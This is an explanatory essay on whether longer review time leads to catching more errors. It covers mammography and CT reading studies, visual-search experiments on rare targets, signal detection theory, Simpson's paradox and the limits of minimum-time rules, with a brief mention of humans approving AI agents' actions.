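# Does time spent reviewing predict catching errors?

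## What would it mean for review time to predict caught errors?

Review work means examining a stream of items to find the ones with something wrong in them. A radiologist in a breast screening programme looks at mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decides whether to call each woman back for further tests. A software engineer reads a colleague's change to a program before it goes live. A person overseeing an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files) answers permission prompts, which are requests to approve or reject a single action before the agent carries it out. An error here can be a tumour on a scan, a bug in a program or a command that would delete the wrong files. Most items contain none, and the record looks the same whether the reviewer passes a faulty item or a sound one.

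That makes the quality of the work hard to see, and managers, courts and regulators often judge it by the time it took, which is easy to record. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, used ordinary hospital records to time seven radiologists who search CT scans of the bowel for polyps. For each report, they measured the time since the same radiologist had signed off the previous one.

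Counting misses takes far more effort. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the screening of 1,069,566 women in England. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them. Another 2,046 were diagnosed after symptoms appeared within the next three years, and the researchers could count them only because the national cancer registry reported the diagnoses to the screening centres. A later diagnosis does not prove that a reader overlooked something. In *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023) had four radiologists re-examine the scans of 51 women in Oslo whose cancers came to light between screening rounds. On the three-dimensional X-rays, the radiologists judged that the original readers should have caught 13 of the cancers, but they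 could see no cancer in 29 cases.

Lawyers have used the log too. *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2020 malpractice claim over a missed bleed in a man's head. According to subpoenaed keystroke data, the radiologist spent six minutes and 27 seconds on the CT exam. The plaintiff's lawyer calculated that this was less than a second per image and argued that the reading had been lax. The case settled for $2 million, according to press reports cited in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin*. In a review that discussed the case, Stephen Waite and colleagues objected that nobody knows how many images a radiologist can read accurately in a given period.

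### The basic measures

Review time, which some researchers call dwell time, runs from when an item opens until the reviewer decides on it. Attended time is the part of review time the reviewer spends examining the item. Logs record review time but give only indirect evidence of attended time. The English mammogram readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman but a mean of 69 seconds, and hard cases, interruptions or both could produce that gap. Obaro and colleagues excluded scans that seemed to take less than five minutes, which they treated as dictated earlier, and scans that seemed to take more than an hour, which they treated as interrupted.

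Pace is the amount reviewed per unit of time, such as lines of code per hour. Workload is the number of items one reviewer handles in a shift or a day. A radiologist who reads slowly for ten hours can have a heavier workload than a colleague who reads quickly for one morning, so evidence about one measure does not necessarily apply to the other.

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer catches, and the rest are misses. In the English figures, screening caught 8,761 of 10,807 known cancers, or 81%. Medical papers call this share sensitivity and often use "detection rate" for the number of finds per hundred or per thousand patients. That number depends partly on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, which was about 1% among the English women. A reviewer whose items contain twice as many errors will find more without being any better,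 so comparing finds per item is fair only when the reviewers have similar items. A false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer flags as faulty, such as a healthy woman whom a radiologist calls back for tests.

Missed errors usually go unseen, but one way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant known ones, called seeded errors, among real items. Airport security does this routinely. Software adds simulated weapons to X-ray images of bags, and because the number added is known, the share that screeners catch gives a detection rate. This rate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to find. People may also work differently when they know they are being tested, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists perform differently in experiments than in the clinic.

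### Three claims

When someone asserts that review time predicts caught errors, the assertion could be any of these:

1. Slower reviewers catch more than faster ones.
2. The same reviewer catches more with more time.
3. Imposing a minimum time raises detection.

Any one of them can be true while the others are false, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

To find out whether slower reviewers catch more errors, a researcher compares the average review times and detection rates of many reviewers working on similar items. The result can be useful even if spending more time doesn't itself help reviewers catch errors. For example, if fast reviewers miss more because they are careless in general, a manager could use logged review times to decide whose work to double-check, although ordering the fast reviewers to slow down might not help.

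Comparing different reviewers can give the wrong answer about whether one reviewer would catch more errors with more time, and can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the speed-accuracy trade-off as a standard example. Faster people are generally more accurate, a pattern that psychologists associate with general mental ability, but the same person makes more mistakes when hurrying.

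The best evidence on this point comes from experiments in which the researcher sets the review time and the reviewer handles comparable items under each condition. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, for instance, high time pressure made people respond faster and detect less. But such experiments usually reduce the time available, so they show that hurried reviewers do worse and leave open whether reviewers already working at a comfortable speed would do better with extra minutes. That depends on the shape of the detection curve, the chance of catching an error as a function of attended time.

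Records of people who choose their own speed are weaker evidence, because people slow down when they are unsure. In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) analyzed 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found that when the same person took slightly longer, their answer was not necessarily more likely to be right. Response time was typically a weak predictor of accuracy. These were tests, not review jobs, but in both cases it is hard to infer cause from time that people chose freely.

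Requiring a minimum review time is an intervention, so only an experiment or a change of policy can test it properly. Ideally, some reviewers must meet the minimum while comparable reviewers do not, and the researcher counts errors caught as well as minutes logged. A minimum can fail in at least two ways even where extra examination helps. A reviewer who must wait thirty seconds for a button to work may look away from the item, which adds to the logged time without adding to the time spent examining it. And if the workload stays fixed, extra minutes on easy items may reduce the time left for hard ones.

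Obaro and colleagues found that the slower of their seven radiologists detected more polyps, so they suggested a minimum of 20 minutes per scan. The suggestion is plausible, because in laboratory work, moving through the virtual bowel faster reduced both the surface that radiologists saw and the number of polyps they found. But Obaro's study didn't test whether radiologists would detect more polyps if a rule made them slow down. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence for meaningful rules is lacking, and that regulating workloads without it can do more harm than leaving them alone.

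### Why raw correlations mislead

The simplest way to analyze a review log is to sort the reviews by length and compare how many errors they caught. The result can be very misleading, mainly because hard cases take longer and people also miss more errors in them. Suppose, for example, that reviewers spend one or two minutes on easy cases and four or eight minutes on hard ones, and that the cases at each of these four review times contain 100 errors.

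| Case | Review time | Errors present | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 minute | 100 | 90 |
| Easy | 2 minutes | 100 | 95 |
| Hard | 4 minutes | 100 | 50 |
| Hard | 8 minutes | 100 | 60 |

Doubling the review time raises the share of errors caught by five percentage points on easy cases and ten on hard ones. But if we pool the reviews and split them at three minutes, the short reviews caught 185 of 200 errors (about 92%) and the long ones 110 of 200 (55%). A manager with only the pooled figures would conclude that spending longer on a case makes reviewers miss more errors, and might press them to hurry. If reviewers cut their time on hard cases from eight minutes to four, they would miss ten more errors in every hundred.

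This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds across a whole population reverses within each of its subgroups. Comparing long and short reviews of equally hard cases avoids the problem. The comparison requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the reviewer's behaviour, such as the size of a code change or the number of images in a scan, and no such measure is perfect.

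Difficulty is a likely explanation for some real findings. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported a study in which diagnostic errors in neuroradiology were associated with longer interpretation times. Harder scans may both take longer to read and lead to more errors, so the result doesn't show that neuroradiologists should read faster. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023) note a related pattern in mental tests in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*. Earlier work linked extra time to right answers on difficult items and among weaker test-takers, and to wrong answers on easy items and among stronger ones. Someone who spends a long time on an easy question is probably struggling with it.

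A second source of confusion works in the opposite direction, making slow reviews look more effective than they are. Finding an error lengthens the review, because the reviewer has to measure, describe and record it. In the Oslo trial, where workstations timed every reading automatically, radiologists using ordinary two-dimensional mammograms spent a median of 25 seconds on healthy women's scans, 32 seconds on scans whose cancer they missed and 88 seconds on scans whose cancer they caught. Some of those 88 seconds may have been the careful look that found the cancer, but the readers also had to specify the type of abnormality for every positive score, and they would naturally look again at anything suspicious. Finding the cancer therefore added some of the time, but we can't tell from the log how much.

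Obaro and colleagues averaged each radiologist's time only over scans in which that radiologist reported no polyp. Colonoscopy services similarly measure how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel in patients without polyps. This gives a clearer measure of how long someone searches, but it describes the reviewer's habits rather than any particular find.

Differences in skill distort comparisons between people, much as differences in difficulty distort comparisons between cases. If the table's rows were labelled "experienced reviewer" and "novice" instead of "easy" and "hard", the arithmetic would be the same. Everyone would gain from more time, yet the quick reviews would look far better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of radiologists looking for bulges in the brain's arteries, the more experienced radiologists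 were both faster and more accurate.

The pattern is sometimes reversed. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* reports a decision experiment in which people who took longer were more often right, with a correlation of 0.57 between a person's average time and accuracy. Its analysis suggests why studies disagree. It describes each person by how fast they gather evidence and how much evidence they require before deciding. Gathering evidence faster and requiring more of it both raise accuracy, but the first shortens decisions and the second lengthens them. Faster people will therefore tend to be more accurate in a group whose members differ mostly in how fast they gather evidence, and less accurate in one whose members differ mostly in how much they require.

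Radiologists disagree about whether faster reading leads to more errors. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, in Radiology Business, describes a literature review by Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin that covers both positions. One is that specialists read quickly because they know the material, and the other is that pressure to produce leads to missed findings. Muroff and Berlin concluded that reading speed does not influence accuracy, since some radiologists are more accurate than others among both the slow and the fast. That may be right about differences between radiologists, but it doesn't show that a given radiologist could read twice as fast without missing more.

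Good design can remove some of these problems. In part of the English mammography data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so scans that came early for one came late for the other. Both experts sped up as they went along, so the speedup can't be explained by easier scans coming last.

### Catching more by seeing better or by flagging more

A reviewer can catch every error without spending any time reviewing by flagging everything. Less extreme increases in caught errors can come from telling faulty items from sound ones more accurately or just from flagging more readily, and a count of caught errors does not distinguish the two.

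Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, makes the distinction precise. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty items tend to give stronger impressions than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If H is the detection rate and F is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, then

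d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination: the distance between the average impressions of faulty and sound items, in standard deviations. The criterion c measures the threshold, and a higher value means a reviewer who is more reluctant to flag.

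Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, 10 of which contain an error. At first, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct items. With more time, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors. Two different changes could explain this improvement.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 8 | 99 |
| Flags more | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 9 | 198 |
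| Discriminates better | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 9 | 99 |

Both changes catch one more error, but the reviewer who merely flags more also raises 99 extra false alarms and gets no better at telling good work from bad. That can be worthwhile if a miss is disastrous and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Even then, an employer who wants more flags can ask for them without paying for longer reviews. A study of review time therefore has to report false alarms as well as caught errors.

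As English mammogram readers worked through 200 women without a break, their mean time per woman fell by a quarter, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. The share of cancers they caught did not measurably change, but the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that is 28,400 fewer unnecessary recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this to readers raising their threshold for recall while remaining about as good at telling cancer from non-cancer. In principle a higher threshold should make readers miss some cancers, but these readers recall so freely that the women they stop recalling mostly have minimal signs. In a Norwegian programme, where readers also sped up during a session, false alarms fell by 19% over the first hundred cases and the cancers caught fell by 5%.

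## How does looking longer lead to finding more, and when does it stop helping?

People who search for something, whether a tumour in a scan or a bug in a program, tend to find the obvious errors early and gain less from each further minute. The detection curve therefore rises steeply and then flattens. The simplest model of that shape treats the reviewer as searching at random:

detection = c × (1 − exp(−t/T))

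In this formula, t is attended time. The ceiling c is the share of errors the reviewer could notice given unlimited time. T is the average time the reviewer takes to notice one of those errors, so it is longer when items are cluttered or errors are inconspicuous. The function exp(−t/T) equals 1 when t is zero and shrinks towards zero as t grows.

The exponential comes from assuming that a reviewer's chance of noticing a findable error in the next second doesn't depend on how long they have already searched. If T is 60 seconds, that chance is roughly one in 60. The chance of not noticing the error for a whole minute is (59/60)^60, a little under 37%, which is close to exp(−1). So the reviewer notices about 63% of findable errors in the first minute, or 57% of all errors if the ceiling is 90%.

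| Attended time | Errors caught | Gain from ten more seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 26% | 10 points |
| 30 seconds | 35% | 8 points |
| 60 seconds | 57% | 5 points |
| 120 seconds | 78% | 2 points |
| 240 seconds | 88% | 0.3 points |

The second minute of review adds 21 percentage points to the share of errors caught, and the third and fourth minutes together add half as much. After four minutes the reviewer still misses 12% of errors, most of which they would never notice.

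Suppose an employer requires reviewers to spend at least 60 seconds on each item. If they examine it for 20 seconds and spend the other 40 waiting for the button to work, they will catch 26% of errors, but a manager who applies the curve to the logged 60 seconds will expect them to catch 57%. Raising the minimum to two minutes would make no difference if reviewers still examined each item for only 20 seconds.

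People can take longer over a search while paying less attention to it, so time alone can be a misleading measure of how carefully they looked. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about the task. When people's minds had wandered, they were less accurate but took slightly longer to decide correctly that there was no T.

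Real searches don't fit the model exactly. A reviewer who needed 60 seconds to cover an item, and never looked at the same place twice, would catch 45% of errors in 30 seconds and reach the 90% ceiling at 60, after which more time would add nothing. Errors also differ in how hard they are to notice. If half of them had a T of 20 seconds and half a T of four minutes, the reviewer would catch 63% in two minutes, 73% in four and 86% in ten. The curve would flatten early because the reviewer had already caught most of the easy errors and was finding the hard ones slowly. A flat stretch in real data is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has reached the ceiling.

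### Which misses can more time repair?

In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked the eyes of people looking for small growths in chest X-rays, and their classification of misses is still in use. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, summarise it as follows:

- In a search error, the eyes never land on or near the target.
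- In a recognition error, the eyes land there but move on within a fraction of a second.
- In a decision error, the person spends time looking at the target and still misjudges it.

The same distinction makes sense outside radiology. A programmer can miss a bug by never opening the file, by skimming past the line, or by reading the line carefully and thinking it is correct.

More time helps most with search errors, because it lets the eyes reach more places. It also corrects many recognition errors by giving the eyes another chance. Wolfe and a different group of colleagues found that when a mammographer's gaze is right next to a lesion, the next glance lands on the lesion only about half the time. They point out that radiologists miss fewer than half of all cancers because their eyes usually return to the area later. Radiologists miss a lesion when they stop reading before their eyes return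 to it. The random-search model assumes roughly this process, with each further moment bringing another chance to notice the same thing.

Looking longer is less likely to prevent decision errors. Someone who has looked at a shadow for several seconds and judged it harmless will probably reach the same judgement after several more, unless they use the time to get new information, such as by comparing the image with an older one. Training or a colleague's opinion is more likely to help. A reviewer can also avoid some decision errors by flagging doubtful items more readily, but this leads to more false alarms.

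Decision errors therefore account for much of the gap between the ceiling c and 100%. The rest comes from errors that leave no visible trace, which no amount of reading time would catch. Some cancers, for example, can't be seen on an earlier scan even in hindsight.

### Would the same person miss it again?

Eye tracking can locate a miss but can't show whether the same person would miss the same thing on another day. To find out, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had people look for a T among Ls and showed them every display twice, shuffled among hundreds of others. If misses are random, the chance of missing a T both times is the product of the two miss rates, so a person who misses 10% of the Ts each time would miss only 1% both times. If the person always misses the same Ts, they would miss 10% both times.

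In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) had people search for Ts in displays that were each shown twice. With white letters on a plain grey background, almost all of the misses were random. On a mottled background meant to resemble a mammogram, people tended to miss the faint Ts both times, while their misses of clearer ones remained largely random. When a display had two clear Ts, people made a miss on both showings of 4.8% of the displays, about what chance predicts. When one of the two was faint, the figure rose to 17.8%, and the repeated misses mostly involved the same letter. This suggests that the faint letter caused the repeated misses, not the display as a whole.

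In the 2024 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the letters were clearly visible but hard to tell apart, because the two strokes of each one crossed. Roughly 70% to 90% of misses were random, depending on the display. In one condition, people missed 41% of the Ts on the first showing and 36% on the second, but only 20% both times. If the misses had been entirely random, they would have missed 15% both times. The displays stayed on screen until the person answered, so people missed Ts because they stopped looking, not because they ran out of time.

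These figures give a rough estimate of the ceiling. If P₁ and P₂ are the two miss rates and P₁₂ is the share missed both times, Li and colleagues estimate the share of targets that a person would miss every time as

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

Putting in 0.41, 0.36 and 0.20 gives about 0.12, which would mean a ceiling of around 88%, however many times people look. A third look would reduce misses from 20% to about 14%. These figures are approximate because they use group averages. Some people are worse at searching than others, and that alone makes misses coincide.

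For a reviewer who follows the detection curve, a second look is just more attended time. Two one-minute looks catch 78% of errors, the same as a single look of two minutes. A second person may do better, because one reviewer may recognise what another can't. If the two reviewers' misses were completely independent, the gain over one person working twice as long would depend heavily on how long each had looked:

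| Total attended time | One reviewer | Two reviewers, half the time each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 78% | 81% |
| 4 minutes | 88% | 95% |

Adding a second reviewer makes little difference at two minutes. By four minutes, a single reviewer has found nearly all the errors they can find alone, and a colleague who tends to miss different errors catches more than half of what the first would still have missed.

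A second reviewer helps most when the two people's misses are completely independent. But a letter that is faint for one person is probably faint for others, although Wolfe and colleagues could not identify any displays that nearly everyone missed. They note that their study was probably too small to detect most such patterns. A pair who flag anything that either finds suspicious will also raise more false alarms. Radiology departments in Europe commonly have two experts read the same case, which reduces misses but takes twice the expert time. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could act as the second reader.

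They also conclude that missing a visible tumour is poor evidence, on its own, that a radiologist was careless, because careful people miss plainly visible targets at random even in simple tasks. Juries in malpractice suits tend to assume that such a miss must be due to negligence.

### Why searchers stop early

A reviewer who finds an error has a natural reason to stop, but one who finds nothing has to decide when to give up. This point is called the quitting threshold, and it largely determines how long reviews last because most items contain no error.

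Stopping sooner when errors are rare can be a sensible use of time. If p is prevalence, and p is small, the chance that the next second of searching turns up an error is approximately

p × (c/T) × exp(−t/T)

Suppose a reviewer always stops when this chance falls below some fixed level. With T at 60 seconds, halving the prevalence makes the reviewer stop about 42 seconds sooner. Someone who used to search for two minutes and catch 78% of errors would now search for 78 seconds and catch 66%, even though their standard for stopping hasn't changed.

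People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in a 2005 experiment. Participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects, in displays somewhat like X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that each run of correct "absent" answers led participants to stop a little sooner, until they were giving up in less time than they typically needed to find a tool.

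The effect appears in experts as well as students. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied expert mammographers in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. According to WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when they came across the cases in ordinary clinical work, but 12% when they read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them. The researchers had picked many difficult cases, so the 30% isn't a normal miss rate for these radiologists. The test sitting also differed from ordinary work in ways besides how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

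The chance of finding a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones. A reviewer who often catches one type of error may therefore be poor at catching another.

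Early stopping is only part of the explanation. Rarity also makes people more reluctant to call something a target once they have looked at it (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and people's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and the true average is lower. The statistics also can't cleanly separate reluctance from early stopping, because a person who inspects less of each display will report fewer things, whether or not they are targets.

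Other evidence suggests that haste does not fully explain the low-prevalence effect. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as they would if they had become readier to say "present", but they did not give that answer any faster. If the effect came only from people rushing their most frequent answer, they should have rushed this one too.

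Inattention may be a third cause. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, the T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others, and several analyses found more mind wandering in the group that saw it rarely. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the T's frequency often added little to their predictions of who would miss it. They still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect too. The evidence depends on people's own reports of what they were thinking about, and being asked so often may have brought their attention back to the task.

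Whether more review time helps depends on why the reviewer is missing errors. A reviewer who quits early would catch more by searching for longer. Extra time is less likely to help someone who has become reluctant to flag things or whose mind is wandering.

The size of the effect also depends on whether people get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared 20% and 80% prevalence in the same letter search, with and without such feedback. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in either respect and raised more false alarms. Many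 working reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so some laboratory results may exaggerate the problem they face. However, Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still observed the effect.

### Attempts to slow searchers down

If people miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, slowing them down ought to help. Experiments have produced conflicting results.

Fleck and Mitroff reported the most encouraging result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothing and food, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Nobody received feedback. The miss rates were as follows:

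| Displays containing a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed: first answers | Corrections allowed: final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, the two groups missed tools at similar rates. Afterwards, the group that could change its answers missed only 10% of the rarest tools. People used the correction key almost entirely to report tools they had just missed, so in many cases they must have noticed the tool as they pressed the key for "absent". They had missed it by answering too quickly, not by searching incompletely. Response times fit this explanation. In the group that could not correct its answers, people responded about a quarter of a second faster to the displays leading up to a missed tool than to those leading up to a tool they found.

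Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves, which goes a little further than their data. The final miss rate was still 4% when tools were common and 10% when they were rare, and with ten people in the group, a modest effect could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. They were more careful about applying the result to medicine. Their participants took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so hasty key presses are unlikely to explain missed tumours.

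Another series of experiments from 2007, by Wolfe, Horowitz and four colleagues, used simulated X-rays of baggage. The experimenters gave participants "speeding tickets" when they answered too fast. They slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets.

Fleck and Mitroff suggested three reasons why the tickets might have failed. People had to track their own speed while searching, which gave them a second task. They may have learned to wait before starting, so that the extra time wasn't spent searching. Or the slowdown may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". The second possibility is a small example of the time floor problem, in which review time increases but attended time does not.

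Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, avoided some of these difficulties by controlling the display instead of penalising the searcher. They split the items into two sets and separated the sets in space, time or both, so people could not rush through everything at once. The low-prevalence effect persisted even when people had to slow down and could correct their mistakes.

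The difficulty of the search probably explains much of the disagreement. A hammer among toys and birds is obvious once you look at it, so a person who misses it has often just answered too soon, and would get it right with a moment's delay or a correction key. In an X-ray of a packed bag, objects overlap, and a knife seen from an odd angle may not look like a knife. People who miss it may never have examined that part of the bag, or may have examined it and decided it wasn't suspicious enough to report. A correction key can't help them because they don't know they made a mistake.

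The hard letter search by Wolfe and colleagues supports this explanation. People had a second after each answer to reverse it, and in one experiment they did so on only about 1% of trials, yet they missed 44% of the targets. This suggests that hasty key presses cause few of the misses when the search is difficult. Half of the displays contained a target, so this experiment did not test the effect of rare targets.

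Difficulty may not fully explain the shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which a forced delay reduced the shift, and in their own analysis its size did not reliably depend on whether people were looking at letters, everyday objects, bags or medical images.

### What has helped

One remedy worked in the 2007 baggage experiments. Partway through a long run of bags with few targets, the experimenters inserted a short burst in which half the bags contained a target. During the burst, they told people after each answer whether it was right. People then caught more of the rare targets in the ordinary bags, where they got no feedback.

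Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the test with 102 students looking for a T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, under ordinary conditions and again with 50 extra displays added. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, with a T in half of them, while others saw them scattered through the session, with a T in every one. Both methods raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays without measurably increasing false alarms. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

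The extra targets seem to have helped people catch more by guiding where they looked, and the additional quarter of a second of searching may have contributed little. When Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes in a later experiment, the extra targets had not led them to inspect more items. People looked more often at items that shared features with the target they had been seeing frequently.

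A related approach is to change what people believe about their own misses. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told people they had missed some targets. Those people then flagged more readily and caught more. A 2025 study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, also reports that false feedback helped, as did motivation. Employers would find this kind of deception hard to justify, and people who flag more readily also tend to raise more false alarms.

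Extra time also helps when people are given something specific to examine. Li and colleagues tried three ways of directing people's attention during a search for faint letters. Drawing a box around every letter reduced misses, but a dot that jumped around the display and a square that swept across it in a spiral did not. On displays without a target, people took about half a second longer on the second search than on the first if boxes were added, and 0.6 seconds less if they were not. Most of the improvement was in repeatable misses, which suggests that the boxes drew attention to faint letters that people would otherwise have passed over again. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which requiring a separate answer for each type of target on a checklist reduced misses and made searches substantially longer.

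Some attempts to make people more thorough have failed, though. Becker and colleagues list several, including eye trackers that showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. In another attempt, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and people often picked the real target, but this amounts to flagging something in every bag. When a later experiment added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect came back.

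Adding known targets to real work, as airports do with simulated weapons, is the most practical of these remedies, but it may help only with errors that resemble the planted ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both Ts and Os, detection of each letter improved according to how often it appeared in the extra displays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports in its title that inserting known cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening".

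## Do radiologists who read faster miss more?

In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested five radiologists on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They sorted 53 scans into four levels of difficulty and established each radiologist's usual reporting time. Each radiologist then read 12 randomly assigned scans at normal speed and 12 others, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed.

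If speed made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the 120 readings as independent, when they came from only five people. Four of the five missed more at the faster speed and one missed fewer. If each had been equally likely to miss more or fewer, at least four would have missed more about 19% of the time. Even if the readings were independent, the data would fit anything from slightly more misses to about six times as many. According to Radiology Business, Muroff and Berlin accept such designs for pilot studies but object when people generalise from them to all radiologists.

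These five radiologists had to read faster than usual, so the experiment can't show that naturally fast radiologists miss more than slow ones. None of them read more slowly than normal either. They made only six major misses at their usual speed, so extra time could have prevented at most six, whereas halving the time added ten.

Time pressure in practice may also do less harm than a uniform doubling of speed. According to Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma*, the researchers pointed out that a radiologist under pressure might put a complex case aside until they are less tired. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases.

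Laboratory studies of chest X-rays have tested a wider range of viewing times. Alexander and colleagues write that radiologists miss more cancers when they see an image for a second or less than when they see it for at least four seconds. In some experiments, though, radiologists did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. They almost always noticed obvious cancers within a quarter of a second and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

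### Errors in everyday work

Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's in London, reviewed two years of errors that his department had discussed at its meetings. He kept the 57 in which the report did not mention the abnormality. For each one, he picked an earlier scan that the same person had reported without error, matching the body part, the reason for the scan and the time of day. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020), CT reports with a miss took 25.8 minutes on average and those without took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

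The study can't support AuntMinnieEurope's report that speed appears to matter less than other human and technical factors, because it compared only reporting times, and Lazic listed interruptions as an uncontrolled influence. It was also too small to rule out an effect of speed. Each group had only 27 CT scans, and reporting times varied widely, so the true average time for scans with a miss could plausibly be eight minutes shorter than for the others, or nearly ten minutes longer.

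Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, used a much larger sample from one academic medical centre. They compared 564 scans on which a neuroradiologist had made an error with 1,019 without one, matched by radiologist and type of scan. Interpretation time, which they measured from when the previous report was completed, averaged 16.3 minutes for scans with errors and 14.8 minutes for the rest. The scans with errors also came from busier shifts, which averaged 50.0 scans, compared with 45.4 for the rest.

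The difference in time became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for shift volume, weekends and other factors. Busy shifts may have hidden the pattern. On busy shifts, radiologists spend less time on each scan and make more errors, which tends to link errors with short times. Among equally busy shifts, a long interpretation time is more likely to mean the scan was difficult, which links errors with long times.

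Interruptions may also contribute, because the recorded reading times included phone calls. Alexander and colleagues cite an average of 72 calls in a typical 12-hour night shift. If calls cause errors as well as delays, errors will be more common in long readings. However, when experimenters telephoned radiologists mid-case, the first call lengthened the reading without affecting accuracy.

Speed may influence which kind of error a radiologist makes. In *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019) sorted 254 errors into abnormalities the radiologist overlooked and abnormalities the radiologist noticed but misjudged. Radiologists averaged 6.0 cases an hour when they overlooked an abnormality and 5.0 when they misjudged one. This fits the idea that hurrying mainly shortens the search. But the study included no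 error-free scans, so it can't show whether faster reading produces more errors overall.

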